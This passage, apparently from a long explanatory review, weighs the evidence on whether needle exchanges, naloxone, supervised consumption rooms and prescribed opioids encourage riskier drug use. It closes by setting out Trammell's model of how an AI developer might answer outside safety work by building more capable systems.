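Baltimore's needle exchange interviewed a sample of clients when they joined, two weeks later and six months later. *Reductions in high-risk drug use behaviors among participants* (1997) reports that risky injecting practices fell among the 221 who completed all three interviews. But the study had no comparison group, and people may join an exchange when their drug use is at its worst, so some might have improved anyway.

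The evidence on treatment is also mixed. Staff at exchanges meet drug users whom no other service sees, and can refer them to treatment. *Three decades of research in substance use disorder treatment*, the Center for Health Care Strategies' summary of a 2023 review, reports strong evidence that exchanges can do this successfully. Yet at an exchange in Portsmouth, Ohio, only 1% of clients accepted a referral in 2018. Funding probably explains part of the difference. Robert Heimer, an epidemiologist at Yale, told Relias Media that exchanges in Connecticut had drawn people into treatment while there was funding for a counsellor, but stopped reducing drug use when the funding ran out.

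### Why exchange users can have more HIV

In 1997, researchers in Montreal and Vancouver reported higher rates of HIV among people who used needle exchanges than among those who used them less or not at all. Opponents of exchanges cited the Vancouver result for years. If it meant that exchanges spread HIV, risk compensation would be more than full, with riskier behavior outweighing the protection from clean needles.

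A simpler explanation is selection bias, meaning that the people most likely to catch HIV are also the most likely to go to an exchange. Someone who injects several times a day needs far more needles than someone who injects at weekends, and has more reason to want them free.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a city has 1,000 people who inject drugs. Half have a 10% chance of catching HIV in a year, and the other half have a 2% chance. An exchange opens and halves the risk for everyone who uses it. It attracts 400 people from the high-risk group and 100 from the low-risk group.

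| | High-risk people | Low-risk people | New infections | Infection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the exchange | 400 | 100 | 21 | 4.2% |
| Do not use it | 100 | 400 | 18 | 3.6% |

Exchange users have more HIV than non-users even though the exchange has halved their risk. The city as a whole has 39 new infections instead of the 60 it would have had without the exchange.

In Tallinn, Estonia, drug users who got syringes from exchanges differed from those who bought them at pharmacies. *Comparison of injecting drug users who obtain syringes from pharmacies* found that 76% of exchange users injected daily, compared with 62% of pharmacy users. Exchange users were also more likely to use fentanyl, to have shared syringes with someone who had HIV, and to be HIV-positive themselves (64% compared with 46%).

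The Vancouver researchers returned to the question with more data in *Frequent needle exchange use and HIV incidence in Vancouver, Canada* (Wood, Lloyd-Smith and colleagues, 2007). Using data from 1996 to 2004 on 1,035 people who injected drugs, they tested other possible explanations for the link between frequent attendance and HIV. They concluded that going to the exchange more often did not increase the risk of infection, according to KFF Health News' *More Frequent Participation in Needle-Exchange Programs Does Not Increase Risk of HIV*.

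Selection may also be why Aspinall and colleagues found a bigger benefit in the better studies. If exchanges attract high-risk clients, a study that fails to adjust for this will understate the protection exchanges give. The bias can also run the other way, since people who take the trouble to fetch clean needles may be more careful in general. Without random assignment, researchers have to argue about which bias is stronger in a given city.

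### More overdose deaths in American counties

In *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (2022), Vanderbilt University economist Analisa Packham compared whole counties instead of individual drug users. This avoids bias from who chooses to attend an exchange, and it picks up effects on people who never visit one. Packham identified 86 exchanges that opened in 79 counties between 2009 and 2016. The main comparison group was 1,491 counties without an exchange.

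Packham used a method called difference-in-differences. She measured how HIV diagnoses and drug deaths changed in each county after its exchange opened, then subtracted the change over the same years in counties without one. The result is the effect of the exchange, provided the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Their trends were similar before the exchanges opened. Packham's preferred analysis also compared counties within the same state and year, so that anything affecting a whole state, such as a new prescription law, would cancel out.

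HIV diagnoses fell by 15.4%, or about one per 100,000 people a year, while opioid deaths rose by 21.6%, or about two per 100,000. On these estimates, the exchanges would have increased total harm, because there were roughly two extra deaths for each HIV diagnosis avoided, and people can live with HIV for decades on treatment.

Packham suggested three ways needle exchanges could increase drug use. Free needles make injecting cheaper. Clients meet other drug users, who may introduce them to new suppliers and stronger drugs. And opening an exchange may make a county seem more tolerant, which could attract users or make arrest seem less likely. Some indirect evidence supported an increase in use. Arrests for opioid possession rose after exchanges opened, and emergency visits rose in states that opened more of them. Packham conceded that some of those visits could be overdoses that would have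 been fatal if the exchange had not taught people to call for help.

Packham ran the analysis in 105 ways. Opioid deaths rose in every one, but the rise was statistically significant at the 5% level in only 76. Deaths from traffic accidents and alcohol did not rise, though they might have if conditions in these counties had been getting worse in general.

In the 24 counties whose exchanges opened between 2009 and 2012, opioid deaths did not rise, and the estimated effect was slightly negative. The whole increase in deaths came from the 55 counties that opened exchanges between 2013 and 2016, just as fentanyl was spreading. Packham reads this as a sign that exchanges are more dangerous when fentanyl is around. But fentanyl could equally have arrived in those counties at about the same time as the exchanges and killed just as many people without them.

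Stacey McKenna makes this argument in the fullest reply, *Study claiming SSPs increase overdoses overlooks nuances of real world drug environments*. Fentanyl spread unevenly, and local health workers may have heard about it early and pressed for an exchange. Comparing counties within a state, as Packham did, would not remove differences between those counties. The similar trends before the exchanges opened do not rule out fentanyl as the cause either, because it can raise deaths very quickly. The counties that opened exchanges also differed from the others to begin with, with about four times the population on average and nearly twice the rate of HIV diagnoses.

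One of Packham's checks gives this objection some support. Counties that already had exchanges are probably more like the counties that opened them, because both have many people who inject drugs. The rise in opioid deaths was only about 9% when measured against those counties, and could have been chance. The check is not decisive, because if fentanyl makes every exchange more dangerous, deaths would have risen in the comparison counties too, and the difference would understate the harm. The rise was also small enough to be chance when Packham included only the 34 states that had supplied complete HIV records.

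McKenna's other objections are weaker. Exchanges that opened and closed before 2017 are mostly missing from the data, so the study might include only places with lasting drug problems, but Packham found just two closures. McKenna also notes that many exchanges operated unofficially before their recorded opening date. That would make the comparison less accurate, usually in a way that makes an effect look smaller.

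The journalist Zachary Siegel objected that the result contradicts three decades of research. *Blame Overdoses on Syringe Programs?* (Siegel 2022) quotes American health agencies as saying that exchanges are not associated with more drug use and that new clients are five times more likely to enter treatment. Packham had already answered much of this, pointing out that most of the earlier research came from the AIDS crisis of the 1990s and dealt with HIV, on which Packham agrees with it. In an *FAQ* about the paper, Packham denied that exchanges are bad and said that other policies are needed to reduce addiction.

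### Existing users, new users and deaths

Needle exchanges do not seem to increase drug use among people who already inject. The Anchorage trial and most of the weaker studies found no increase in injecting. Packham's survey of the older literature, including reviews by the US General Accounting Office and the World Health Organization, found no link between exchanges and how much existing users take.

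Those reviews also found no increase in new users, but this is harder to study because researchers cannot easily follow people who have not yet started. There is some indirect evidence from exchange clients, many of whom should be beginners if exchanges were drawing people into injecting. In Tallinn, only 6% of exchange users had been injecting for two years or less, compared with 16% of pharmacy users. In Portsmouth, the average client was 38 and had first injected at 27. These figures do not rule out that exchanges lead some people to start by making injecting seem more acceptable, since those people might buy their needles elsewhere.

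National figures could capture that, and a 2007 paper is titled *More free syringes, fewer drug injectors in the case of Spain*. Mackey and colleagues excluded it from their review because it measured an outcome the review didn't cover. A national trend has many possible causes, so Spain's figures can show at most that a large supply of free needles doesn't necessarily produce more injectors.

The effect on deaths is the least settled of the three. More frequent injecting alone can't easily explain a 21.6% rise in a county's opioid deaths. If a new exchange reached half of the people who inject, and deaths rose in line with injections, its clients would have to inject about 43% more often. The Anchorage trial would probably have detected an increase that large. Packham suggests that clients meet suppliers of stronger drugs, which would make each injection more dangerous and could raise deaths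 without so large an increase in injecting. The Anchorage trial has little bearing on this explanation because fentanyl was not yet on the market there.

Fentanyl, which arrived at the same time as the exchanges, seems more likely to explain most of the rise, since no increase followed the early openings. But the exchanges may still have had a smaller effect, and fentanyl is so lethal that a small increase in use would outweigh the HIV benefit.

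An exchange's other services may matter a good deal here. *Overdose Education and Naloxone Distribution Within Syringe Service Programs* (Lambdin, Bluthenthal and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2013 survey in which only 55% of American exchanges taught people to handle overdoses and gave out naloxone. The rest were protecting their clients from infection while overdose was becoming the greater danger.

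## Do naloxone, supervised consumption rooms and prescribed drugs lead to riskier use?

Naloxone probably does not lead people to use drugs more dangerously, although a well-known American study concluded that it does. Supervised consumption rooms don't seem to either, but there is less evidence on them. Prescribed opioids are the hardest to judge. After British Columbia began offering them across the province in 2020, recipients seem to have been less likely to die, but more people in the province were hospitalized with opioid poisoning.

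All three services protect people from overdose, which a clean needle does not. In principle, this makes the net effect of risk compensation easier to measure than it was for needle exchanges. If someone takes a bigger dose because there is naloxone in the house, the naloxone and the bigger dose both change the chance of a fatal overdose, so overdose deaths reflect the net effect.

### Naloxone laws and overdose deaths

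Americans used to need their own prescription for naloxone, and many people worried about legal liability if they prescribed it or gave it to someone who had overdosed. States responded with naloxone access laws, and every state had passed one by 2017. The broadest laws let doctors prescribe the drug to a friend or relative of the person at risk, or let pharmacies supply anyone who asked.

In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018), the economists Doleac and Mukherjee used the dates of these laws as a natural experiment. They compared changes in deaths, arrests and hospital visits between states that had passed a law and states that had not yet done so, using difference-in-differences, the method Packham later applied to needle exchanges. They focused on urban areas, where a bystander or an ambulance is more likely to be nearby, and adjusted for steady trends in each state, for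 police numbers and for other opioid laws. Most of their data ran from 2010 to 2015.

| Outcome | Change after a naloxone law |
|---|---|
| Google searches for naloxone | up 7% |
| Google searches for drug rehabilitation | down 1.4% (weak evidence) |
| Arrests for possessing opioids | up 17% |
| Arrests for selling opioids | up 27% |
| Opioid-related emergency visits | up 15% |
| Opioid-related theft | up 30% (weak evidence) |
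| All theft | up 0.3% (could be chance) |
| Opioid deaths | no significant change |

The increase in opioid-related theft was small in absolute terms, at 0.4 extra thefts a month per million residents.

Doleac and Mukherjee concluded that each use of opioids had become less likely to kill, but that people cancelled the benefit by using more often or taking stronger drugs. This would be full risk compensation. In the Midwest, where opioid deaths rose by 14%, the added risk would have outweighed the benefit.

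Deaths would also have stayed level if the laws had put too little naloxone into circulation. Doleac and Mukherjee had no national figures on distribution, so they relied on Google searches. They had figures for Baltimore, where a city programme increased the number of kits it gave out from 42 a month to 769 after Maryland widened access. But Maryland's law took effect in October 2015, three months before the study's data ended, so most of that increase came too late to affect the results. Smart, Pardo and Davis (2020), in *Systematic Review of the Emerging Literature on the Effectiveness of Naloxone Access*, concluded that the laws increased the distribution of naloxone but the evidence on deaths was inconclusive.

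The rise in emergency visits is ambiguous too. As the health writer Jan Greene reported, critics pointed out that people given naloxone are supposed to go to hospital afterwards, so someone who would have died at home may become an emergency patient instead. Doleac and Mukherjee had considered this and argued that deaths should then have fallen. They also cited a Baltimore survey in which people were less likely to call an ambulance after naloxone training.

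A third complication is that people whom naloxone saves may go on using drugs, and may steal or overdose again. This would increase arrests and emergency visits even if nobody took more risks than before. Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledged that they could not separate this effect from risk compensation. In *The moral hazard of quantitative social science*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) objected to their listing it among the laws' unintended consequences, because the laws were meant to keep drug users alive.

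Gelman also distrusts arguments in which an indirect effect outweighs the direct one, though the history of antilock brakes and low-tar cigarettes suggests that this can happen. His more damaging criticism was that, ignoring the curves Doleac and Mukherjee had drawn through the data, he could see no jump in deaths on the graphs when the laws took effect, even in the Midwest. He also warned that trends over time could easily produce false results, because 39 states had changed their laws between 2013 and 2015.

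Fentanyl was spreading in the same years, so the study has the same weakness as Packham's. Adjusting for a steady trend in each state does not fix this. Deaths involving fentanyl rose by 84% in the Midwest after states passed naloxone laws, though the evidence for this was weak. Doleac and Mukherjee suggested that naloxone had made users less careful about what they bought, but states may have passed the laws because deaths were already rising.

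The regional results also depended heavily on single states. The Midwestern increase was no longer statistically significant without Michigan. In the Northeast, deaths had appeared to fall, but they rose significantly without New York. Deaths tended to fall where there were more treatment centres, so Doleac and Mukherjee thought access to treatment might explain the differences between places, but they had too little data to be sure. The abstract of their published version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), leaves out the Midwest and says that naloxone has "a clear and important role in harm reduction".

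The most direct challenge is *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)* (Alexeev, 2026), in which Sergey Alexeev, a health economist in Sydney, tried to reproduce the results. He found that some of the law dates were wrong, nobody could verify the source of the Google data, and the statistical tests were invalid. After correcting these problems and using a stricter comparison, he found that naloxone laws had no effect on emergency admissions for opioids. He described this estimate as "a very precise zero" to Filter, a news site sympathetic to harm reduction. Filter's report, *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*, adds that he found missing quarters in the hospital data for 15 states and almost no opioid-related thefts in the police records for 2015.

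Alexeev's correction removes the main evidence that naloxone laws led to more overdoses. It does not show that the laws saved lives, because his new estimate covers emergency admissions, not deaths.

### Why another study found fewer deaths

Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, also compared states before and after they passed naloxone laws and found that opioid deaths fell by 9–10%. The reduction seems to have come mainly from states that passed their laws before 2011.

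Much of the disagreement comes from the years the two studies covered. Rees and colleagues used data from 1999 to 2014, so they could see what happened before and after the early laws. Doleac and Mukherjee's data on deaths began in 2010, so they had no "before" period for states that had already passed a law and could not measure its effect there. The two teams were largely studying different laws, and the later ones took effect as fentanyl was spreading.

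Doleac and Mukherjee preferred their own result because they used monthly county figures instead of yearly state figures and adjusted for more of the other opioid laws. Those are real advantages, but their data cannot be used to measure the effect of laws passed before the data begin. Rees and colleagues, for their part, cannot show that the later laws worked as well as the early ones. States that acted first may have had unusually active local programmes, in which case those programmes would explain part of the laws' apparent effect.

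The type of law may also matter. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Rees and colleagues reported 13% fewer deaths where states had decriminalised the possession of naloxone without a prescription. Such a law lets drug users carry naloxone without fear of arrest, which probably does more good than letting pharmacists stock it.

Richard Frank, who co-wrote the Health Affairs critique *Does Naloxone Availability Increase Opioid Abuse?* (2018), and his colleagues tried to measure the supply of naloxone directly, using sales data. Higher sales were associated with fewer deaths, according to VICE News. Sales are a better measure than Google searches, but people buy more naloxone where overdoses are common, which should make the drug look less effective than it is.

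The dates on which states passed naloxone laws may not be enough to settle the question. In *When effects cannot be estimated*, Rudolph, Gimbrone and colleagues (2021) explain that a comparison needs similar states with and without a law. By 2017 every state had one, so the last six states to pass a law had no others to be compared with. States also tended to pass several overdose laws together. In 63% of states, a naloxone law came within two years of a Good Samaritan law, which gives some legal protection to people who call for help at an overdose. A study that leaves out the Good Samaritan law will attribute that law's effects to the naloxone law, while a study that includes it may have too few states that passed only one of the two to separate their effects. Rudolph and colleagues recommend asking a narrower question, such as what would have happened if each state had passed its law a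 few years later.

### What people do after they get naloxone

The studies of state laws infer behaviour from deaths, arrests and hospital visits. Researchers can also ask people who have received naloxone how they use drugs.

The best of these studies is *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* (Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues, 2023). It drew on 1,328 people in Melbourne who inject drugs, whom researchers interviewed about once a year. Its main result comes from only the 189 who gave interviews both before and after they learned to use naloxone and received a supply.

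Compared with their own earlier interviews, these people injected 4% more often after the training. When the researchers also adjusted for changes in things like housing, income and drug treatment, injecting was 9% lower. Neither figure was distinguishable from no change. The simple average rose from 10.0 to 12.9 injections a week, but some people had given many more interviews than others before their training, so the before and after averages gave different weight to different people.

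The adjusted estimate had a 95% confidence interval from a 31% fall to a 20% rise, so the study does not rule out a modest increase in injecting. By the break-even formula, if people did inject 20% more, naloxone would still reduce deaths as long as it made each injection more than a sixth less likely to kill. A second analysis, which used only the last interview before training and the first one after it, found almost no change, but its interval included a rise of up to 56%. If injecting rose that much, naloxone would have to cut the risk of death per injection by more than a third to reduce deaths overall.

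The Melbourne researchers also asked how often people used drugs alone. This matters because someone who has overdosed usually needs another person to give them naloxone. Participants injected alone about 38% of the time both before and after the training. They also took benzodiazepines, sedatives that make an opioid overdose more dangerous, about as often as before.

Colledge-Frisby and colleagues summarise a review by Tse and colleagues (2022), which found five studies of heroin use after people received naloxone. None found an increase, and some found a modest decrease. *Can we prevent drug related deaths by training opioid users* describes one of the five, in which participants used less heroin six months after their training. The researchers attributed this partly to the fright of watching someone overdose. But few of the five studies adjusted for other changes in people's lives. People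 may seek training after a bad period and improve anyway, and they may tell interviewers what they think the interviewers want to hear.

These studies could also miss changes in other people's behaviour. A person with naloxone mainly protects friends, who may be the ones who take more risk. In interviews at American treatment centres, most relevant accounts described no change in drug use, but a few people said that they or their friends had become more reckless, for example by injecting heroin that contained fentanyl. State-wide surveys can detect part of this effect. McClellan and colleagues (2018), whose results Drug Policy Facts reproduces, found 14% fewer opioid deaths in states with naloxone laws and no link between the laws and non-medical opioid use. The 2017 version of *With a Little Help from My Friends* also found no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers.

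Surveys also include people who have never used opioids, who are missing from studies that follow drug users. Bruzelius and colleagues (2023) studied American teenagers, the group most likely to contain future users, and found no association between wider access to naloxone and more heroin use.

There are good reasons to expect that naloxone does little to encourage riskier use. Doleac and Mukherjee rightly point out that people with addictions respond to incentives. When heroin became scarce and expensive in Australia, for instance, existing users cut down. But users notice a higher price at every purchase, whereas naloxone only matters after an overdose. It also reverses the high and can bring on withdrawal, so people who inject drugs dislike receiving it. In Hedlund's terms, they know about the safety measure but gain little by relying on it.

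### Supervised consumption rooms

Overdoses happen regularly in supervised rooms, but people almost never die there. There were more than 60,000 overdoses in Canadian rooms between 2017 and 2024 and no deaths on site, according to *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality* (Garipy, Prowse and colleagues, 2025). Even if clients took much larger doses inside the rooms, the number of deaths would hardly change. The rooms could increase total deaths only if they led people to take more risk elsewhere, or drew in people who would not otherwise have used drugs.

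Some rooms have rules that make the second possibility less likely. In Switzerland, which opened the first room in 1986, the rooms admit only adults with an established addiction, not first-time users. Clients must also live in the city or canton, which limits how much a room can draw drug users from elsewhere.

There is little direct evidence on how much people use drugs. *Do Drug Consumption Rooms Reduce Drug-Related Hospitalizations?* (Armendariz, 2026) cites a Dutch study (Franco and Koster, 2024) in which residents of neighbourhoods near new rooms reported less drug use than before. This is useful because it covers people who never visit a room, though a neighbourhood survey may miss the heaviest users. *Safe Supply at Insite, North America's First Supervised Consumption Site*, a 2026 case report from Vancouver, states that evaluations of Insite found no increase in drug use or crime.

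Insite, a supervised consumption room, opened in 2003 in Vancouver's Downtown Eastside, a poor neighbourhood with a very high rate of overdoses. Marshall and colleagues (2011) found that overdose deaths then fell significantly within 500 metres of the building, but did not fall significantly farther away. This is the pattern one would expect if the room was responsible, since most people will not travel far to inject. A citywide change, such as a weaker supply of heroin, should have reduced deaths in other neighbourhoods too. In Sydney, however, researchers found no change in local deaths after a similar room opened in 2001.

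Both studies predate fentanyl. Garipy and colleagues therefore reviewed research published from 2016 to 2024 and found six studies, all Canadian. The two with the best comparison groups found no significant province-wide effect in British Columbia or Ontario. Results varied by city. Edmonton had about six fewer deaths a month after its rooms opened, while Lethbridge had no change. In Ontario, one study linked the rooms to fewer deaths in London and Thunder Bay but not in the province as a whole.

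The lack of a province-wide effect is weak evidence about whether the rooms work, because they supervise so little of the drug use. In Ontario they cover less than 1% of the occasions when someone is at risk of an overdose. Even if all of those occasions were perfectly safe, deaths would fall by roughly 1%, far too little to detect. The British Columbia study also had to leave out the Downtown Eastside, because no other area was similar enough to compare with it.

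The same small coverage limits what these studies can show about risk compensation. A large rise in deaths across whole provinces would probably have appeared in the data, and none did. But if a few hundred clients used drugs more dangerously at home, the harm would be as hard to detect as the benefit.

The Swiss results are more favourable, and they draw on unusually detailed hospital records. Armendariz followed admissions from 1998 to 2022 as consumption rooms opened in different cities, and compared people living near them with people living farther away. Within five kilometres of a new room, drug-related admissions fell by about 35%. Fatal cases also fell by 35%, while admissions for narcotic poisoning rose by a similar proportion. Armendariz interprets this as people surviving overdoses that would otherwise have killed them.

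Defenders of naloxone gave the same explanation for the rise in American emergency visits, and here the fall in deaths supports it. Some of the rise in poisonings could still come from additional overdoses. Hospital records also leave out people who die before they reach a hospital, who may make up a large share of fatal overdoses. The estimates are based on rooms in a handful of cities, and admissions rose after some of the newest rooms opened. The result is encouraging about deaths, but it does not establish whether people used more drugs.

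Neighbours and politicians often worry more about crime than about clients' health. In New York, Chalfin and colleagues (2023) found no significant increase in crime around the city's first two supervised consumption rooms. *Toronto's Supervised Consumption Sites and Local Crime* (Panagiotoglou, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports that break-ins rose immediately after rooms opened and then declined month by month, while assaults, robberies and several kinds of theft also trended downwards. Crime increased around some sites, but not around most. Crime rates are little evidence of whether drug users take more risks with their own health, but crime affects people who never agreed to have a room on their street.

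### Prescribed opioids in British Columbia

Prescribing differs from the other services because it supplies the drug that causes the harm. A tablet from a pharmacy has a known strength and contains no fentanyl unless fentanyl was prescribed. The danger is that someone other than the patient may take it. This is called diversion, and it includes selling, trading and giving away tablets.

Swiss heroin clinics give patients little opportunity for diversion. They accept long-term users for whom at least two other treatments have failed, and patients take their heroin at the clinic, several times a day. These restrictions also keep participation low. The number of patients has stayed between 1,500 and 1,800 for two decades, while more than ten times as many people have received methadone or a similar medicine.

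British Columbia took a looser approach in March 2020, as the pandemic began, when it let doctors and nurse practitioners prescribe opioids to people at high risk of overdose. *Safer Opioid Supply, Subsequent Drug Decriminalization, and Opioid Overdoses* notes that patients could receive up to 14 tablets a day of hydromorphone, an opioid painkiller, as well as long-acting morphine. Prescribers decided whether patients had to take the drugs in front of a health worker. The province made the policy permanent in July 2021 and added stronger drugs, including injectable fentanyl. By June 2023, the program had 4,619 patients.

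*British Columbia's Safer Opioid Supply Policy and Opioid Outcomes* (Nguyen, Mital and colleagues, 2024) compared British Columbia with Manitoba and Saskatchewan, which had no such policy. British Columbia's quarterly rate of hospital admissions for opioid poisoning rose by 3.2 per 100,000 people relative to the other two provinces. The paper describes this as a 63% increase, but its baseline of 5.7 per 100,000 would make it 56%. Admissions rose further after British Columbia expanded the policy in 2021, as one would expect if the policy was the cause.

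The change in deaths was not statistically significant, but this is little reassurance. The best estimate was a 36% increase, and the confidence interval ran from a fall of about 29% to a doubling, so the results are compatible with the policy having prevented many deaths or caused many.

The policy's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of other changes in 2020. The pandemic closed services and left more people using alone, and street drugs became more toxic. Nguyen and colleagues found a larger increase in admissions when they excluded the first year of the pandemic. They also adjusted for steady trends in each province, but this would not account for a sudden change in British Columbia's drug supply. When they compared the province with six others instead of two, the increase in admissions was smaller, at 2.0 per 100,000, but still statistically significant.

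Studies of the patients themselves are more favourable. The Vancouver case report cites Canadian research suggesting that people who receive a prescribed supply are less likely to die of an overdose. In the main British Columbia study, Slaunwhite and colleagues (2024) compared recipients with similar people who had not received the drugs, and found that recipients were less likely to die in the week after a pharmacy dispensed their opioids.

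### Why patients and provinces can fare differently

Selection could explain part of the contrast, as it did with needle exchanges, but here it probably makes the service look better than it is. Someone who goes to a pharmacy regularly may have a more stable life than someone who doesn't. Researchers can match people on their medical records, but the records don't show who had a bad week and missed an appointment.

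A real benefit to patients may be too small to show up in provincial figures. Suppose that 50,000 people in a province use street opioids and 2% of them die each year, which makes 1,000 deaths. A programme that enrols 4,000 of them and halves their risk would save 40 lives a year. Total deaths would fall by only 4%, which is less than they might vary from one year to the next.

Now suppose that patients sell some of their tablets, and that these cause 60 deaths among people outside the programme. Total deaths rise by 20. A perfect study of the province would find that the programme did more harm than good, even though a perfect study of patients would find that it halved their risk.

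Diversion can reduce risk as well as increase it. A buyer who takes hydromorphone in place of street fentanyl is probably safer as a result, but a sale to a teenager who would otherwise have taken nothing creates a new risk. Some patients may also find hydromorphone too weak after years of fentanyl and sell it to buy fentanyl, which leaves them no safer than before. The overall effect depends on how common each kind of sale is, and nobody has good figures on that.

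Nguyen and colleagues suggest that diversion may have contributed to the rise in hospital admissions, but they had no data on who had taken diverted tablets. They also mention that more people may have misused prescription opioids because more were available, and that British Columbia's street drugs may have become more dangerous than those of other provinces. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know which drugs the additional patients had taken and where they got them.

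Diversion differs from risk compensation because it can raise total drug use even if every patient is as careful as before. Someone who buys cheap hydromorphone from a patient may not feel any safer, but has more of the drug to take.

### Policy since 2023

Governments have made naloxone easier to get while placing more restrictions on supervised consumption rooms and prescribed drugs. *Implementation of Medication Disposal Programs and Availability of Same-Day Naloxone* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved a naloxone nasal spray for sale without a prescription in 2023. American supervised consumption rooms have depended on state or local support. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal officials not to give discretionary addiction grants to harm-reduction and safe-consumption programmes that, according to the order, only make illegal drug use easier.

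Canada has gone further with both services, but has since scaled some of this back. Ontario barred supervised rooms near schools and child-care centres in 2025, which forced several to close. In February of that year, British Columbia responded to reports of diversion by moving to supervised dosing, which requires patients to take their prescribed opioids in front of a health worker. This brings the province closer to the Swiss model. It should reduce diversion, but it will probably also put off some of those at greatest risk, who may not be able to attend a pharmacy or clinic several times a day.

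### How far the evidence supports the usual claim

Supporters of harm reduction often say that it rarely leads to riskier behaviour. For naloxone, there is positive evidence that any increase in risky behaviour is small. Researchers have looked for an increase both among people who received the drug and across whole states, and the main study that found one did not hold up after Alexeev's corrections. These studies could still have missed a rise in injecting of about 10%, but naloxone would not need to be very effective to outweigh it.

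The claim that supervised rooms don't lead to riskier use rests more on a lack of evidence that they do harm. The Dutch survey found less drug use near them, and neither the Canadian nor the Swiss studies found an overall rise in deaths. But hardly anyone has measured whether clients take more risks outside the rooms, and most rooms handle too small a share of drug use for any such effect to show up in death statistics.

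The evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim that prescribing opioids for patients to take home leads to riskier use. The rise in hospital admissions may have had other causes. Patients appear to benefit, but the risk to other people is unresolved, and a study that follows only patients cannot measure it.

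## How would an AI developer be expected to respond to better safety technology?

A developer that fears a catastrophe might respond to better safety technology by building more capable systems, possibly so much more capable that the risk goes up. The same technology would make a developer safer if it is already going as fast as it can, because it isn't holding back out of caution.

The economist Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, sets out the reasoning with a small mathematical model. He uses AI as his running example, but says he does not know whether the effect is large there. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, discussed risk compensation in AI under the name "the dangerous valley problem". Trammell's model produces such a valley, in which safety work first lowers the chance of survival and later raises it.

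### A model of one developer

In Trammell's model, people outside the company first do an amount of safety work, S, and then a single developer chooses the capability, C, of the system it releases. Setting C to zero means releasing the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe, rather than giving up AI.

The chance of survival is exp(−C/S), or e (about 2.72) raised to the power −C/S. Survival is certain when C is zero, and becomes less likely as C rises and more likely as S rises. Doubling both C and S leaves the chance of survival unchanged.

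If there is no catastrophe, the developer's payoff is C + k, and a catastrophe counts as zero. So k is the value the developer places on life without the risky system, compared with a catastrophe. Trammell measures capability by how much the developer values it, which is why one more unit of C always adds one unit to the payoff. The expected payoff is the chance of survival multiplied by the payoff:

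exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in C raises the payoff by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The developer does best by raising C until the two are equal, which happens when C + k = S. It therefore chooses

C = S − k

or zero if S is smaller than k. Putting this choice back into the formula for survival gives

exp(−(1 − k/S))

As S grows, k/S shrinks, so the chance of survival falls whenever k is positive.

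Suppose k is 1. At S = 1 the developer takes no risk, and survival is certain. At S = 2 it chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is about 61%. At S = 4 it chooses C = 3, and the chance falls to about 47%, so both improvements in safety have made survival less likely.

The break-even rule gives the same answer. Raising S from 2 to 4 halves the danger of each unit of capability, so doubling C would cancel the gain. The developer triples C, so compensation is more than full.

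This developer is right, by its own standards, to take the extra risk each time, because its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.2 and then to 1.9. It also meets all of Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation, since it knows about the safety work, wants more capability and can choose freely.

### Why a cautious developer compensates more

Safety work backfires when the developer values life without the system (k is positive), because a developer with more to lose is more cautious to begin with and so has more caution to give up. If k is zero, the developer's extra risk-taking exactly offsets any safety work, and the chance of survival stays at 37%. If k is negative, the developer considers life without the system worse than a catastrophe, so it takes large risks from the start, and safety work does some good.

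Trammell compares the developer to a shopper. When carrots become cheaper, a shopper may buy more carrots and the same number of potatoes, or may switch from potatoes to carrots. Safety work similarly reduces how much survival the developer gives up for each extra unit of capability. With k at zero, the developer chooses more capability and the same amount of survival. With k above zero, it treats the two more like substitutes and gives up some survival for more capability.

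This effect does not depend entirely on the formula for survival. When C is zero, survival is already certain, so safety work can help only at higher levels of capability. Trammell concludes that safety work must therefore act like a subsidy for capability over some range. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the formula. He also tries a second formula, in which the chance of survival is 1 − C²/S. With k at zero, the chance of survival then stays at two thirds instead of 37%. With k at 1, safety work still backfires, but the chance of survival never falls below two thirds. The percentages in the example are therefore only illustrations.

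Overestimating how much safety work has been done can increase the risk. If the developer thinks people have done twice as much as they really have, then with k = 1 and S = 2 it chooses C = 3 instead of 1, and the chance of survival is 22% instead of 61%. Smokers were similarly led to believe that low-tar cigarettes were safer than they were.

The model also assumes that the developer does no safety work of its own, so it leaves out the possibility that the developer would cut back when outsiders do more. It assumes, too, that the developer responds immediately. If the developer had to commit to a level of capability before the outsiders did their work, there would be no compensation. Trammell thinks reality lies between these extremes, because companies respond to new safety work, but only after a delay.

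### What a ceiling on capability changes

So far, the developer can always gain by increasing C. In practice, C usually has a limit, because at some point extra capability costs more than it brings in, or nobody knows how to build it. Suppose C cannot go above 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability, no ceiling | Survival, no ceiling | Capability, ceiling of 3 | Survival, ceiling of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
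| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 5 | 43% | 3 | 61% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

The developer reaches the ceiling at S = 4. After that it can't use additional safety to gain capability, so all of the benefit goes to survival. But the chance of survival only returns to its S = 2 level at S = 6, and even S = 30 does not restore the complete safety of S = 1, when the developer released nothing risky.

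In Trammell's account, aviation followed a similar course. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are. Once planes were safe enough for many people to use, further improvements made each flight much safer, and pilots had little to gain by taking more risks in response. Even a pilot who ignored safety could save passengers only a little time and money. Racing drivers can still gain a lot from going slightly faster, which is how Trammell explains why NASCAR drivers offset more of the benefit of safety improvements.

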